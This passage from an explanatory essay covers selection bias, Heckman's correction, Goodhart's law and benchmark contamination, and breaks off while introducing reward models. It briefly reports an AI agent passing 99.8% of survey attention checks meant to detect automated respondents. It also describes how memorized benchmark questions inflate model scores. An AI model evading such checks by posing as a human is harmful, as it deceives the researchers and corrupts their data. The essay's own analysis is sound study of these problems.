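Dataset builders have since changed their methods. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed "datasheets", which record how a dataset's creators collected it and what it leaves out. WILDS, a 2021 collection of benchmarks, tests models on data from hospitals and wildlife cameras that supplied none of the training data. Builders also moved from thousands of pictures to billions from the web, but these larger, more varied collections still differed from one another. In 2024 Zhuang Liu and Kaiming He repeated the game of guessing which dataset a picture came from, using three huge web collections, and a modern network was right for 84.7% of new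 pictures. The network was much better than the 2011 program, so comparing their accuracy doesn't show that bias has grown. A model trained on a recognizable dataset also doesn't necessarily fail on other data.

### Why large samples can be worse than small ones

In 2018 the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published an exact formula for the error of a sample average:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ.

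Here f is the share of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the answers in the population, and ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the sample and giving a high answer. Random selection keeps ρ very close to zero. If people select themselves, ρ may be small but need not shrink as the population grows. The size of the random sample that would be equally accurate is approximately

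f / ((1 − f) × ρ²).

Meng considers a set of surveys covering 1% of American voters, about 2.3 million people. In a large 2016 survey, Meng estimated that ρ, the correlation between responding and supporting Trump, was roughly −0.005. With that correlation, the 2.3 million responses would be about as accurate as a random sample of 0.01 / (0.99 × 0.000025), or about 400 people.

The Digest did much worse. Its ballots came from about 5% of the people who voted, and its error of 19.6 points implies a ρ of about −0.09. Its 2.3 million ballots for the two main candidates were about as informative as six randomly chosen voters. The formula shows how little a large sample helps, but it can't correct a poll in advance because nobody can calculate ρ without knowing the true result.

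American vaccination surveys in 2021 were a hard test of Meng's argument, because the government's count of doses later supplied the true figure. Valerie Bradley, Shiro Kuriwaki and colleagues, including Meng, compared three surveys in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*. A survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated first doses by 17 percentage points in May, and at its worst it was no more accurate than a random sample of ten people. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per wave was 14 points too high. A panel run by Axios and Ipsos, with about 1,000 responses, was close to the true figure.

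Both large surveys used weights. The Facebook survey's weights adjusted for age and sex, but not for education or race. The Census Bureau's weights adjusted for all four, but its estimates were still far off, so vaccinated people must have been more likely to respond for reasons the weights did not capture. Researchers who ran the Facebook survey replied that they designed it to track changes and compare places, not to estimate national levels. A constant bias would not distort a trend, but this one grew during the spring.

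### Language models as survey respondents

Some researchers now have language models answer surveys in place of people. They typically describe a person, such as a 40-year-old nurse from Ohio, and ask the model to answer as that person would. In 2023 Lisa Argyle and colleagues reported that GPT-3, prompted this way, reproduced many patterns in American political surveys.

The web text used to train these models is a very large but nonrandom sample. People who write a lot are overrepresented, people who write nothing online are mostly absent, and nobody knows anyone's chance of inclusion. Developers then change the model's answers by training it on human feedback. A researcher can make the simulated respondents match the census by age, sex and education, but this only corrects the mix of people described. If the model is wrong about what older nurses think, simulating the right number of them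 won't correct the error.

In 2025 Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson compared answers from four language models with those of 3,200 people from 16 demographic groups. The models' answers tended to vary less than those of a group's members, and sometimes matched outsiders' ideas of the group better than members' own descriptions. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues gave a model extensive data about particular Americans and compared its answers with theirs in 19 studies. The correlation averaged only about 0.2. The personal data helped the model tell people apart, but did not substantially improve its estimates of the population average. The model did better for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate views. This could be because the training text overrepresents such people, or because their answers are more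 predictable.

An earlier study was more encouraging. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues simulated 1,052 people using two-hour interviews with each of them. The simulations matched the participants' answers to a standard social survey 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. But this method still leaves the problem of selecting a sample of people to interview.

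Researchers can collect thousands of simulated answers for very little money, but if a model is 10 points wrong about a question that divides people evenly, even a million simulated answers are only as informative as answers from 25 randomly chosen people. In 2025, Chengpiao Huang, Yuhang Wu and Kaizheng Wang proposed using earlier questions with known human answers to choose how many simulated answers to count, so that the confidence interval stays wide enough to cover the human result.

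Researchers can also ask a small random sample of people the same questions and use prediction-powered inference to correct the model's average. They then have to make sure that the respondents are human. In November 2025 Sean Westwood reported that an AI agent had passed 99.8% of the attention checks that online surveys use to detect careless or automated respondents.

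## What can be learned when outcomes are recorded only for those selected?

Weighting can't repair a sample when unrecorded factors affect both who gets into it and the outcome. This problem is hard to avoid when an outcome exists only for people somebody approved. A bank finds out whether a person repays only if it makes the loan, and the hiring firm has ratings only for the 200 applicants it hired. Life insurers were among the first to work with records like these.

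### Insured lives and annuity buyers

Insurers' "select" tables separate people who have just passed a medical examination from those who passed one years ago. Murphy and Papps (1922), in *Construction of Mortality Tables from the Records of Insured Lives*, print part of such a table, based on British offices' records from 1863 to 1893. It implies these death rates for policyholders aged 25:

| Time since buying the policy | Deaths per 1,000 in the next year |
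|---|---|
| Just bought | 4.5 |
| 1 year | 6.0 |
| 2 years | 7.0 |
| 3 years | 7.5 |
| 4 years | 7.6 |
| 5 years | 7.7 |

Murphy and Papps warn that comparisons of companies' death rates will mislead anyone who ignores when the policies were bought. If half of one company's 25-year-olds have just bought their policies and the other half bought theirs five years ago, their death rate will be 6.1 per 1,000. If a second company chooses customers equally well but only a tenth of its 25-year-olds are new, their death rate will be 7.3 per 1,000.

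The effect was largest among the young. Moir (1919), in *Sources and Characteristics of the Principal Mortality Tables*, gives British death rates with and without the first five years of each policy. Leaving those years out raises the rate at age 20 from 4.0 to 6.5 per 1,000, but the rate at age 50 only from 15.0 to 15.5, partly because fewer of the older policyholders had recently seen the company's doctor.

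Two groups with the same kind of policy could also have very different death rates. The Gotha Life Office in Germany sold endowment policies, which pay out at a set age or at death, whichever comes first. Customers who asked for these policies had unusually low death rates. The company also required applicants it considered poor risks to take endowments, and their death rates were well above those of people with ordinary life insurance.

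Annuities tend to attract people who expect to live long, unlike life insurance, which some people buy because they are ill. In 1808 the British government began to sell annuities at prices based on the Northampton table. According to Moir, speculators bought annuities on the lives of carefully chosen healthy people, and the government lost nearly $10 million in eleven years. The government's actuary, John Finlaison, pointed out the mistake in 1819, but about ten more years passed before anyone corrected it. The annuities would have been too cheap even for ordinary buyers, because Richard Price had built the Northampton table from burial records without a census, which made death rates look too high.

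Economists call this problem adverse selection. People often know more about their own risk than an insurer does, and those who will cost the insurer most have the strongest reason to buy. Finkelstein and Poterba, in *Selection Effects in the United Kingdom Individual Annuities Market*, compared people who chose to buy an annuity with people whose pension rules required one. A 65-year-old man had a 41% chance of living to 82 in the general population, 48% among compulsory buyers and 56% among voluntary buyers.

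Insurers set their prices accordingly. After allowing for interest, a standard voluntary annuity returned about 87 pence per pound paid to a 65-year-old man with average life expectancy, and about 99 pence to the typical buyer. People who expect an ordinary lifespan have a reason not to buy, and if they stay away, the remaining buyers will live even longer on average.

Wealth, rather than private knowledge of health, may explain some of this difference. Richer people live longer and may buy more annuities simply because they have more money, which Finkelstein and Poterba call passive selection. Most British insurers recorded only a buyer's age and sex, so they couldn't adjust for wealth. Private knowledge probably matters too. Finkelstein and Poterba's *Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets* (2004) found that annuitants' death rates varied with the payment timing they had chosen and with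 whether the annuity could pay out to their estate.

An insurer can use records of its customers' deaths to correct its prices, but those records don't show how long the people it rejected would have lived. Moir raised this problem when discussing a large American and Canadian study of policyholders with medical conditions. Companies had accepted these people at ordinary prices, so the policyholders "must have been unusually good in every respect except for the particular impairment". The study probably understated the danger of the conditions for applicants in general.

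### Correlations among people who were hired

Selection can also make a good test look weak. If the firm hires only high scorers, its employees' scores are close together and can explain little of the variation in their ratings. Psychologists call this range restriction, and the statistician Karl Pearson published the standard correction in 1903.

The correction assumes that the firm hired on test scores alone. In that case, hiring doesn't change the slope of the line that relates ratings to scores, or the scatter around it. Suppose the correlation among the hires is 0.3, and measure their scores and ratings in units of the hires' own standard deviations. The slope is then 0.3 and the variance around the line is 1 − 0.3², or 0.91. If the applicants' scores are spread twice as widely, the variance of the ratings would have been 0.3² × 2² + 0.91 = 1.27 had the firm hired everyone. The correlation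 among all applicants would have been

0.3 × 2 / √1.27 = 0.53.

In general, if r is the correlation among the hires and u is the applicants' standard deviation divided by the hires',

corrected correlation = u × r / √(1 + r² × (u² − 1)).

A ratio of two is realistic, since hiring the top fifth of applicants on a normally distributed score roughly halves the spread.

Robert Thorndike's 1949 textbook *Personnel Selection* gave an example from the wartime experiment that admitted pilot trainees regardless of their test scores. Among 1,036 of these men, the combined test score had a correlation of 0.64 with success in training. Among the 136 who would have met the standard used late in the war, the correlation was only 0.18. If the scores followed a normal curve, the formula raises 0.18 to about 0.4, still well short of 0.64. Chance could explain the shortfall, because the formula removes the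 bias on average but enlarges the sampling error. With 136 men, the 95% interval around 0.18 runs from about 0.01 to 0.34, and 0.34 would correct to 0.64.

The formula doesn't work if the firm also hired for qualities it didn't record, as it did with the 20 low scorers who had impressed a manager. Including them lowered the correlation to zero, which the formula leaves unchanged.

Selection on two qualities can even create a relation between them. The American statistician Joseph Berkson described this in 1946 using hospital records. Suppose 10% of people have diabetes and 10% have gallbladder disease, and that neither affects the chance of having the other. Half of the people with each disease go to hospital because of it, and 10% of all people go for other reasons. Gallbladder disease will then affect 14% of the hospital's diabetic patients and 38% of its other patients. The rates differ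 because patients without diabetes must be in hospital for some other reason, and gallbladder disease is a common one. A researcher with only these records might wrongly conclude that diabetes protects the gallbladder.

### Heckman's two equations

Heckman encountered the problem while studying what determines women's wages. Wage records existed only for women with jobs, and a woman who could earn little might have decided not to take one. Heckman's 1979 paper *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error* showed how to estimate and remove the resulting bias, using one equation for selection and another for the outcome.

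In the hiring example, let w be an applicant's recorded features that affect hiring. The firm hires the applicant if

w·γ + u > 0,

where γ holds the weight of each feature and u stands for everything unrecorded that influenced the decision, such as the impression the applicant made at interview. The rating that the applicant would get if hired is

y = x·β + ε,

where x holds the features that affect the work, β their weights, and ε the unrecorded influences. Heckman assumed that u and ε follow normal curves jointly, with standard deviations of 1 and σ and a correlation of ρ. If interviewers can recognize good workers, ρ is positive.

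Mai and Wu (2023), in *On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model*, set out the steps that follow. The average rating of hires with given features is x·β plus the average of ε among those hired. Because u and ε are jointly normal, ε equals ρσu plus a part unrelated to u. The unrelated part averages zero among the hires, but u does not, because the firm hires an applicant only when u is greater than −w·γ. For a normal curve, the average of u above that point is

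λ = φ(w·γ) / Φ(w·γ).

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area to its left, which is also the applicant's chance of being hired. Statisticians call λ the inverse Mills ratio. Therefore

average rating among hires = x·β + ρσλ.

Suppose an applicant had an even chance, ρ is 0.6 and σ is 10 rating points. Then w·γ is zero, φ is 0.399, and λ is 0.399 / 0.5, or about 0.80. The bias is 0.6 × 10 × 0.80, or about 4.8 points. It grows as the chance of being hired falls:

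| Chance of being hired | λ | Bias in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.19 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 4.8 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 10.5 |

Recording outcomes only for those hired can hide almost all of a test's value. Suppose a firm hires 90% of applicants with high scores and 10% of those with low scores, and the high scorers would do 10 points better on average if everyone were hired. The few low scorers who were hired were strong in other ways, so the firm's records will show a difference of less than one point.

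Heckman called the bias a specification error because it resembles the error from leaving an input out of a regression. Here the missing input is λ. To add it, the analyst first uses the records of all applicants, hired or not, to estimate each one's chance of being hired, and calculates λ from that chance. The analyst then regresses the hires' ratings on x and λ. The coefficient of λ estimates ρσ, and the other coefficients describe applicants in general. A coefficient of λ near zero suggests that unrecorded factors did little to bias the sample.

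### A variable that affects only selection

The two-step method needs at least one variable that changes the chance of selection but has no effect of its own on the outcome. Economists call this requirement an exclusion restriction, and the variable an instrument. If the same features appear in both equations, λ depends only on features already in the regression and can be distinguished from them only by its slight curvature. As the chance of selection rises from 16% to 50% to 84%, w·γ rises in equal steps and λ falls from 1.53 to 0.80 to 0.29. Mai and Wu note that λ is close to a straight line over a wide range, so the regression can barely separate the effect of λ from that of x.

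An instrument solves this by giving similar people different chances of being hired. Suppose the firm assigns applicants to interviewers at random. The strict interviewer hires 30% and the lenient one hires 70%, and neither is involved in the work afterwards. With the same ρ and σ as before, people hired by the strict interviewer will get ratings about 4 points higher on average. The interviewer can't have made them better workers, so the gap must come from selection. λ is 1.16 for the strict interviewer and 0.50 for the lenient one. Dividing 4 by the difference between these two values gives an estimate of about 6 for ρσ, which is correct.

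Good instruments are hard to find. Economists studying women's wages have often used the number of young children, which affects whether a mother takes a job. But children may also affect the wage an employer offers her, for example because she has spent years out of work, and then the correction will be wrong. The records can't show whether this is so, since they don't include the wages that women without jobs would have been offered.

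In 1983 Arthur Goldberger showed that the method can also give badly wrong estimates if the errors aren't normally distributed. Patrick Puhani reviewed simulation studies in 2000 and concluded that, without an instrument, an ordinary regression on the selected cases is often the better choice. The ordinary regression is biased, but the corrected estimates may vary so much that they are further from the truth on average.

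Mai and Wu tried to automate the choice of instrument. They choose which of the features that affect selection to leave out of the outcome equation with a program, based on the model's fit and the range of ρ that the user considers plausible. This is useful when there are hundreds of candidates. But a good fit among selected cases doesn't show that a feature has no effect on the outcome, so someone still has to justify that claim using knowledge of how selection worked.

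### Bounds that need no model of selection

The American economist Charles Manski proposed a more cautious approach around 1990. Instead of modeling the missing outcomes, the analyst works out what the answer would be if they were all as bad as possible, and then if they were all as good as possible. If a share p of people were selected and the outcome is either success or failure,

lowest possible success rate = p × success rate among the selected

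highest possible success rate = p × success rate among the selected + (1 − p).

Suppose 80% of the firm's 200 hires turn out well. The success rate among all 1,000 applicants must then lie between 16% and 96%. The width of this range equals the share of applicants without outcomes, so hiring the same share from a million applicants wouldn't narrow it.

Assumptions can narrow the range. If the firm assumes that the people it rejected would have done no better than those it hired, the upper limit falls to 80%. Randomly assigning interviewers also helps, because each one sees a similar group of applicants. If the lenient interviewer hires 70% of applicants and three quarters of them do well, the success rate for all applicants lies between 52.5% and 82.5%. The strict interviewer hires only 30%, so even if 90% of them do well, the limits are 27% and 97%, which don't narrow the range further.

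These ranges are often too wide to base a decision on. Heckman's method gives a single estimate from the same data, but much of its extra precision comes from assumptions about people whose outcomes nobody has seen. Reporting both shows readers how much the estimate depends on those assumptions.

### Rejected borrowers

Lenders had argued about missing outcomes for decades before machine-learning researchers took up the subject. They called it reject inference when they estimated how rejected applicants would have repaid. Some gave more weight to accepted borrowers who resembled rejected applicants. Others assumed that rejected applicants would default more often than accepted ones with similar records, perhaps twice as often, and added them to the data on that basis.

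In 1993 the British statisticians David Hand and William Henley argued that such methods can't work reliably without further information or assumptions. A lender can't tell from accepted borrowers' records whether "twice as often" is right. It can get the missing information by accepting a few applicants it would normally reject, though it will make some extra bad loans. If it accepts a random one in 50 of them, every applicant has a known chance of selection, so it can use Horvitz and Thompson's survey estimator, giving each of these borrowers a weight of 50.

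The problem may be small for some lenders. In 2003 John Banasik, Jonathan Crook and Lyn Thomas used data from a lender that had accepted almost everyone, and compared a model built on all applicants with one built only on those whom an older scoring rule would have accepted. The two were almost equally accurate. That is less surprising when a formula makes the decisions, because it uses only recorded features and so selects on observables. A loan officer who also judges applicants in person can make the problem worse.

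### How machine learning adopted Heckman's problem

Some machine-learning researchers drew explicitly on Heckman's work. In *Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities are Both Unknown*, Zadrozny and Elkan (2001) predicted how much people would give to a charity, using data from a 1998 contest. The amounts were known only for people who had donated. They recognized this as what econometricians call sample selection bias and based their solution on Heckman's. They estimated each person's chance of donating, then used that estimate as an additional input when predicting the amount. On the contest data, their methods did better than MetaCost, an established method for decisions in which some mistakes are worse than others.

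Three years later, Zadrozny's *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* (2004) gave machine learning a general definition of the problem. Selection could depend on neither the features nor the label, only on the features, only on the label, or on both. Zadrozny wrote that econometricians usually assume it depends on both, but the rest of the paper assumes it depends only on the features, which is selection on observables.

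Zadrozny's reason was that an economist who wants to interpret the coefficients must keep variables that affect only selection out of the outcome equation, while a developer who only wants accurate predictions can include every variable that affects selection. For example, a model that predicts a treatment's side effects should include every factor doctors consider when deciding whom to treat, even factors that don't influence the side effects.

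The argument works if those variables are in the records. If a doctor withholds a treatment because a patient looks frail, and nobody writes that down, the model will be wrong about untreated patients, even if nobody is interested in its coefficients. Zadrozny acknowledged that the assumption might be false in practice but defended it as more realistic than the usual assumption that selection is unrelated to anything. That was true, but it left out the case that had led Heckman to develop the method.

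Zadrozny showed that selection that depends only on the features needn't harm methods that model the chance of each label directly, such as logistic regression. In one experiment, people under 30 were nine times as likely as older people to enter the training data. As the training set grew, logistic regression nearly caught up with a version trained on unbiased data, while naive Bayes, a simpler method that treats features as independent within each class, got worse. The result for logistic regression depends on its curve having the right shape, since Shimodaira had shown that a model too simple for the true relation needs weights to correct for the selection.

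Zadrozny also argued that correcting for selection bias matters more in testing than in training, because a biased test set gives the wrong average accuracy for any method, even one like logistic regression that can learn well from a biased sample.

Most later work kept the assumption of selection on observables. Mai, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust Classifier under Missing-Not-at-Random Sample Selection Bias*, found that few methods for training classifiers dealt with labels missing for unrecorded reasons. One reason is that Heckman's formula is for linear regression, and adding λ to a classifier doesn't generally remove the bias. The econometrician William Greene had developed a method for nonlinear models that estimates selection and outcome together. Mai and colleagues adapted it for classifiers by giving the unlabeled cases provisional labels. They proved that this reduces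 the bias in the quantity the classifier minimizes if a large enough share of the labels is missing. However, the provisional labels come from a model trained on the selected cases and can repeat its errors.

### Judges who release different numbers of people

American judges often decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. A model can predict who will fail to appear in court, but only released defendants can miss a court date. This makes it difficult to compare the model with the judges. If the model would release someone whom a judge jailed, nobody knows whether that person would have appeared, and the judge may have seen something in court that isn't in the records.

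Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017 and proposed a way to compare a model with human decision-makers. Their method, contraction, uses the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of the 90 miss a court date. Stricter judges, with similar cases, release 80, and 15 of them miss one. The researchers take the 90 defendants released by the lenient judges and count the ten with the model's highest risk scores as jailed. If six of those ten missed a court date, 12 of the remaining 80 did. The model then does better than the stricter judges at the same release rate, and every outcome in the calculation is known.

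The comparison works only if the judges, like Heckman's interviewers, get their cases more or less at random. Even then, it can show what would happen if a model jailed more people than the lenient judges did, but not what would happen if the model released people those judges jailed.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, applied the method to records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth and had a 9.9% lower rate of missed court dates. If the model had selected the same number of additional defendants to jail, the rate would have fallen by 20.1%. With the model's selections, jailing only 2.8 percentage points more defendants could have achieved the same 9.9% reduction as the judges.

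The study is better known for larger figures. It estimated that the model could have reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed court dates. Both figures involve releasing people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to estimate what those people would have done from the behavior of released defendants with similar records. They examined how the results would change if the jailed defendants had been riskier than they looked, but the contraction results are still more secure because they need no such estimate. Neither set of figures shows what would happen if judges received the model's advice, since they might ignore it or have aims besides getting defendants to court.

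### Heckman's correction for neural networks

Contraction evaluates a model but doesn't correct its predictions. Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested whether Heckman's equations could correct the predictions of neural networks. Howe simulated cases in which the outcome followed a curve plus random noise, and selection depended on the input, an instrument and an unrecorded factor. In the hardest setting, that factor had a correlation of 0.9 with the noise. Half of all cases entered the training data, but very few came from some parts of the input range.

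Each method trained five networks and used them to give an interval that should contain 90% of new outcomes. The table shows the share of outcomes that fell inside the interval and the average error of the central prediction, for cases with at most a 30% chance of selection. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Method | Instrument available? | Outcomes inside the interval | Average error |
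|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | Yes | 64.4% | 0.441 |
| Weighting by the true selection chances | Yes | 43.1% | 0.678 |
| Heckman's two steps | Yes | 88.9% | 0.002 |
| Heckman's two steps | No | 40.3% | 0.778 |
| Both equations fitted together | No | 84.7% | 0.582 |

Weighting did worse than no correction, even though Howe used the exact chances of selection. Cases that entered the data despite a low chance of selection usually had a large unrecorded advantage, and weighting gave them the most influence. The five ordinary networks were overconfident because they all learned from the same biased sample and made the same mistake, so their agreement made the intervals narrow.

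The two-step correction removed almost all of the error only when there was an instrument. Without one, it still did somewhat better than ordinary networks, whose intervals contained only 28.8% of the outcomes. Fitting both equations together gave badly biased predictions without an instrument, even though the intervals contained 84.7% of the outcomes. The five networks disagreed so much that their intervals were wide enough to contain most outcomes, so high coverage did not mean the predictions were accurate.

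The simulation favored Heckman's method because Howe generated the data with normal errors and a valid instrument, as the method assumes. In a harder test, Howe used real data on California house prices and wine quality but again chose which cases to leave out. The two-step correction had the most accurate intervals for the kinds of cases that selection had mostly excluded, although no method reached the intended 90% coverage for those cases. These experiments show that the correction can work with neural networks, but not how often real datasets contain a suitable instrument.

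Howe suggests some places to look for an instrument. Different hospitals, sensors or annotators may collect data at different rates for reasons unrelated to the outcome, and some systems make a small share of their decisions at random to learn from the results. A lender also creates an instrument when it uses a lottery to accept a few applicants it would otherwise reject.

Published benchmark results have no obvious instrument. Researchers choose which benchmarks to report, and may leave out those on which their system did badly. Howe applied Heckman's model to results from Papers with Code, a website that collected published scores until 2025. In 8 of 13 analyses, the estimated correlation between reporting a result and doing unexpectedly well on it was exactly 1 or −1, a typical sign that the data can't determine the correlation. The other five estimates included 0.87 for a pair of image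 benchmarks and −0.90 for machine translation. Howe proposes using page limits and benchmark release dates as instruments, since both affect which results appear in a paper. Page limits seem safer, because a benchmark's age may also affect how well systems do on it.

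## What happens to a measure when the measured respond to it?

People responded to the government's annuity prices by buying or staying away, which changed who appeared in the records. People who can't avoid a measurement can still change their behavior to get a better score. If applicants learn that the hiring firm's test rewards fast reading, some will practice it. Their scores will rise, and the firm will no longer be able to tell from its old records what a given score means. In the 1970s, three social scientists described versions of this problem that people now often treat as one.

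### Campbell, Goodhart and Lucas

Donald Campbell, who had criticized the Head Start evaluation, proposed that the more officials use a public statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. Some American police departments, for example, judged themselves by the share of crimes they solved. Officers could raise that share by not recording a complaint until they had solved it. Burglars could also get lighter sentences by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, probably including some they hadn't committed, which raised the share but corrupted the justice system. Campbell took this evidence seriously but admitted that most of it was anecdotal.

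In *Problems of monetary management* (1975), Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, proposed that a statistical relationship used for forecasting "will tend to collapse" once officials rely on it to control something. Central banks had recently begun to set targets for the money supply, usually choosing the measure of money that had the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and those for the chosen measures had often done worst. Picking the best of many noisy records would explain why the chosen measures fell back toward the others, but not why they did worse.

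Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that his original line was a humorous throwaway with no deeper analysis behind it. Marilyn Strathern reworded it in 1997 into the better-known version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *goodhart as epistemologist* objects that Goodhart was making a technical point about regularities and, given his job, can hardly have opposed targets in general.

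Robert Lucas's theory was that people make decisions partly by predicting what the government will do, so a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another. Suppose unemployment falls by half a percentage point for every point of inflation above what people expect. If people have always expected 2%, unemployment will have been a point lower in years with 4% inflation than in years with 2%. A government that adopts 4% permanently will get this benefit only until people come to expect 4%.

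Nobody in this example falsifies a figure or tries to meet a target. Better auditing might solve Campbell's problem with police records, but solving Lucas's problem requires a model of how people form expectations. Goodhart thought that his law contained the core of Lucas's critique and was more general, because authorities who set a target also want to report success and may overlook manipulation.

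### Audit tests in schools

Campbell's clearest example came from Texarkana, where schools paid contractors according to how much pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. An outside evaluator discovered this, but the scores alone would have looked like evidence of learning.

Most coaching is less blatant. A teacher may practice the usual question formats or drop topics that the test rarely covers. Daniel Koretz, an American education researcher, studied the effect by giving pupils an audit test, a second test of the same subject that teachers had no reason to prepare them for. In 1991 Koretz and colleagues published results from a large city school district that had replaced its standard test. The average in third-grade mathematics fell by about half a school year when the test changed, then recovered over four years. When the researchers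 then gave the old test to a random sample of classes, scores on it had fallen by about half a year, so the recovery on the new test didn't reflect a general improvement in mathematics.

In 1998 Koretz and Sheila Barron compared Kentucky's gains on its state test, which determined rewards and penalties for schools, with its gains on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which had no consequences for schools. The gains are in standard deviations of pupils' scores.

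| Subject and grade | Years | Gain on state test | Gain on national test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, grade 4 | 1992–94 | 0.76 | −0.03 |
| Mathematics, grade 4 | 1992–96 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Mathematics, grade 8 | 1992–96 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

The gain on the state test is the sum of real learning and whatever coaching added. Testing more pupils only makes the estimate of that sum more precise. The gain on the national test reflects real learning but little of the coaching, so researchers can compare the two gains to separate learning from coaching. In fourth-grade mathematics, 0.44 of the 0.61 gain on the state test, or about 70%, did not carry over to the national test.

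Low effort on a test that doesn't count wouldn't affect the gain if pupils tried equally little in both years. Differences in content are a more serious objection, since Kentucky's pupils could have learned things that only the state test covered. That could explain part of the gap in mathematics, but it is less plausible in reading, where the state had drawn on the national test's framework and a very large gain on the state test did not appear at all on the national one.

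An audit test stays informative only while nobody prepares for it. In 2010 Koretz and Anton Béguin proposed putting some unfamiliar questions into every regular test, so that schools would always face a small audit.

### Leaked benchmark questions

Language models learn from web text, which often includes benchmark questions and their answers. Developers call this contamination. It has the same effect as the teaching in Texarkana, although the developer may not know it has happened.

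In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote roughly 1,200 new arithmetic word problems to match GSM8K, a widely used benchmark. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models did about equally well on both sets. Models that were better at reproducing the text of GSM8K tended to drop more, which suggests that they had partly memorized it.

The new problems served as an audit test, but they could show contamination only if they were as hard as the old ones. ImageNet-v2 had a similar purpose, and noisy ratings made its pictures harder than its builders intended. Koretz's method of comparing gains may partly solve this. If a developer's new model beats the previous one by 10 points on the old benchmark and by 3 on the new one, a constant difference in difficulty is less likely to explain the gap between those gains, although scores near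 the top of either scale could still distort the comparison.

Keeping the test secret prevents memorization but not training on very similar questions. American educators argued about the same practice after Texarkana. Almost all condemned teaching the test's own questions, but they disagreed about tutoring pupils on similar ones from other tests.

### Applicants who adapt to a rule

Computer scientists have studied such responses mathematically since at least the 2000s. In 2016 Moritz Hardt, Nimrod Megiddo, Christos Papadimitriou and Mary Wootters published a model that they called strategic classification. A "Jury" announces a rule for accepting people. Each "Contestant" then changes their features from x to whatever x′ maximizes

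benefit of the decision on x′ − cost of changing x to x′.

The Jury wants to make the right decision about the original x, so it has to choose a rule that works after everyone has responded to it. According to the paper, financial policymakers call this problem Goodhart's law. The paper's game follows the form of the leader-and-follower contests that the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described in 1934.

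Suppose the hiring firm wants everyone who would score at least 70 without coaching, and applicants think a job is worth the coaching needed to gain up to ten points. If the cutoff is 70, everyone who starts at 60 or above will get in. If the firm raises the cutoff to 80, only those who started at 70 or above can reach it, so the firm hires exactly the people it wants. But good applicants who started between 70 and 79 now have to pay for coaching they wouldn't have needed if nobody had gamed the test. The firm also has to know what coaching costs applicants. If some can buy points at half the usual cost, they can reach 80 from 60.

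Hardt and colleagues proved that a nearly optimal rule is easy to compute for some cost functions but intractable in general. Their model treats every change as gaming, but an applicant who practices solving problems may become better at the job. In 2019 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan studied how to design rules that encourage useful effort over gaming. The firm would need something like Koretz's second test to find out whether a particular rule has succeeded.

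### Repeated retraining

When data changes, developers often retrain the model on newer records. In 2020 Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Hardt asked what happens if the model itself causes the change. They called this performative prediction, and strategic classification is a special case of it.

Let D(θ) be the distribution of cases that results when people use model θ. A model θ* is performatively stable if

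θ* = the θ that minimizes the average loss on D(θ*).

In other words, θ* is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so retraining doesn't change it.

For example, suppose a bank charges a group of borrowers more interest when it predicts more defaults, and the extra interest makes repayment harder:

actual default rate = 6% + 0.5 × predicted default rate.

The bank starts by predicting 6% and then uses each round's actual rate as its next prediction.

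| Round | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| 3 | 10.5% | 11.3% |
| 4 | 11.3% | 11.6% |
| Eventually | 12.0% | 12.0% |

The model that predicts 12% is stable, and it will be accurate on new loans. But half of the defaults are caused by the bank's own pricing. Perdomo and colleagues also defined a performatively optimal model, which minimizes the loss after accounting for the model's own effect on the data. Here the stable model is also the optimal one, because the loss measures only the accuracy of predictions. A bank that wanted fewer defaults would have to include that goal in its objective.

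Retraining settles down only if people's response is weak enough. If the 0.5 were 1.2, the default rate would rise to 13%, 22% and 32% in the first three rounds. Perdomo and colleagues proved a general condition,

ε < γ / β,

where ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β how quickly the slope of the loss can change. With squared error, as in the bank's case, the condition requires the coefficient to be below 1.

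The paper took its vocabulary from work on performativity in economics and sociology, including Donald MacKenzie's research on how financial theories change markets. The mathematical question goes back at least to 1954, when Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, asked whether a public forecast can be right if people react to it. They showed that a correct forecast exists if the reaction is continuous and the outcome has fixed limits, as a vote share does. The bank's 12% is such a forecast. The 2020 paper added a condition under which ordinary retraining will find a stable model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner discussed this history in a 2023 review.

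### Optimizing against a reward model

A measure can also fail without anyone reacting to it, if a training procedure optimizes hard enough for high scores. To train a language model on human approval, developers usually fit a reward model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

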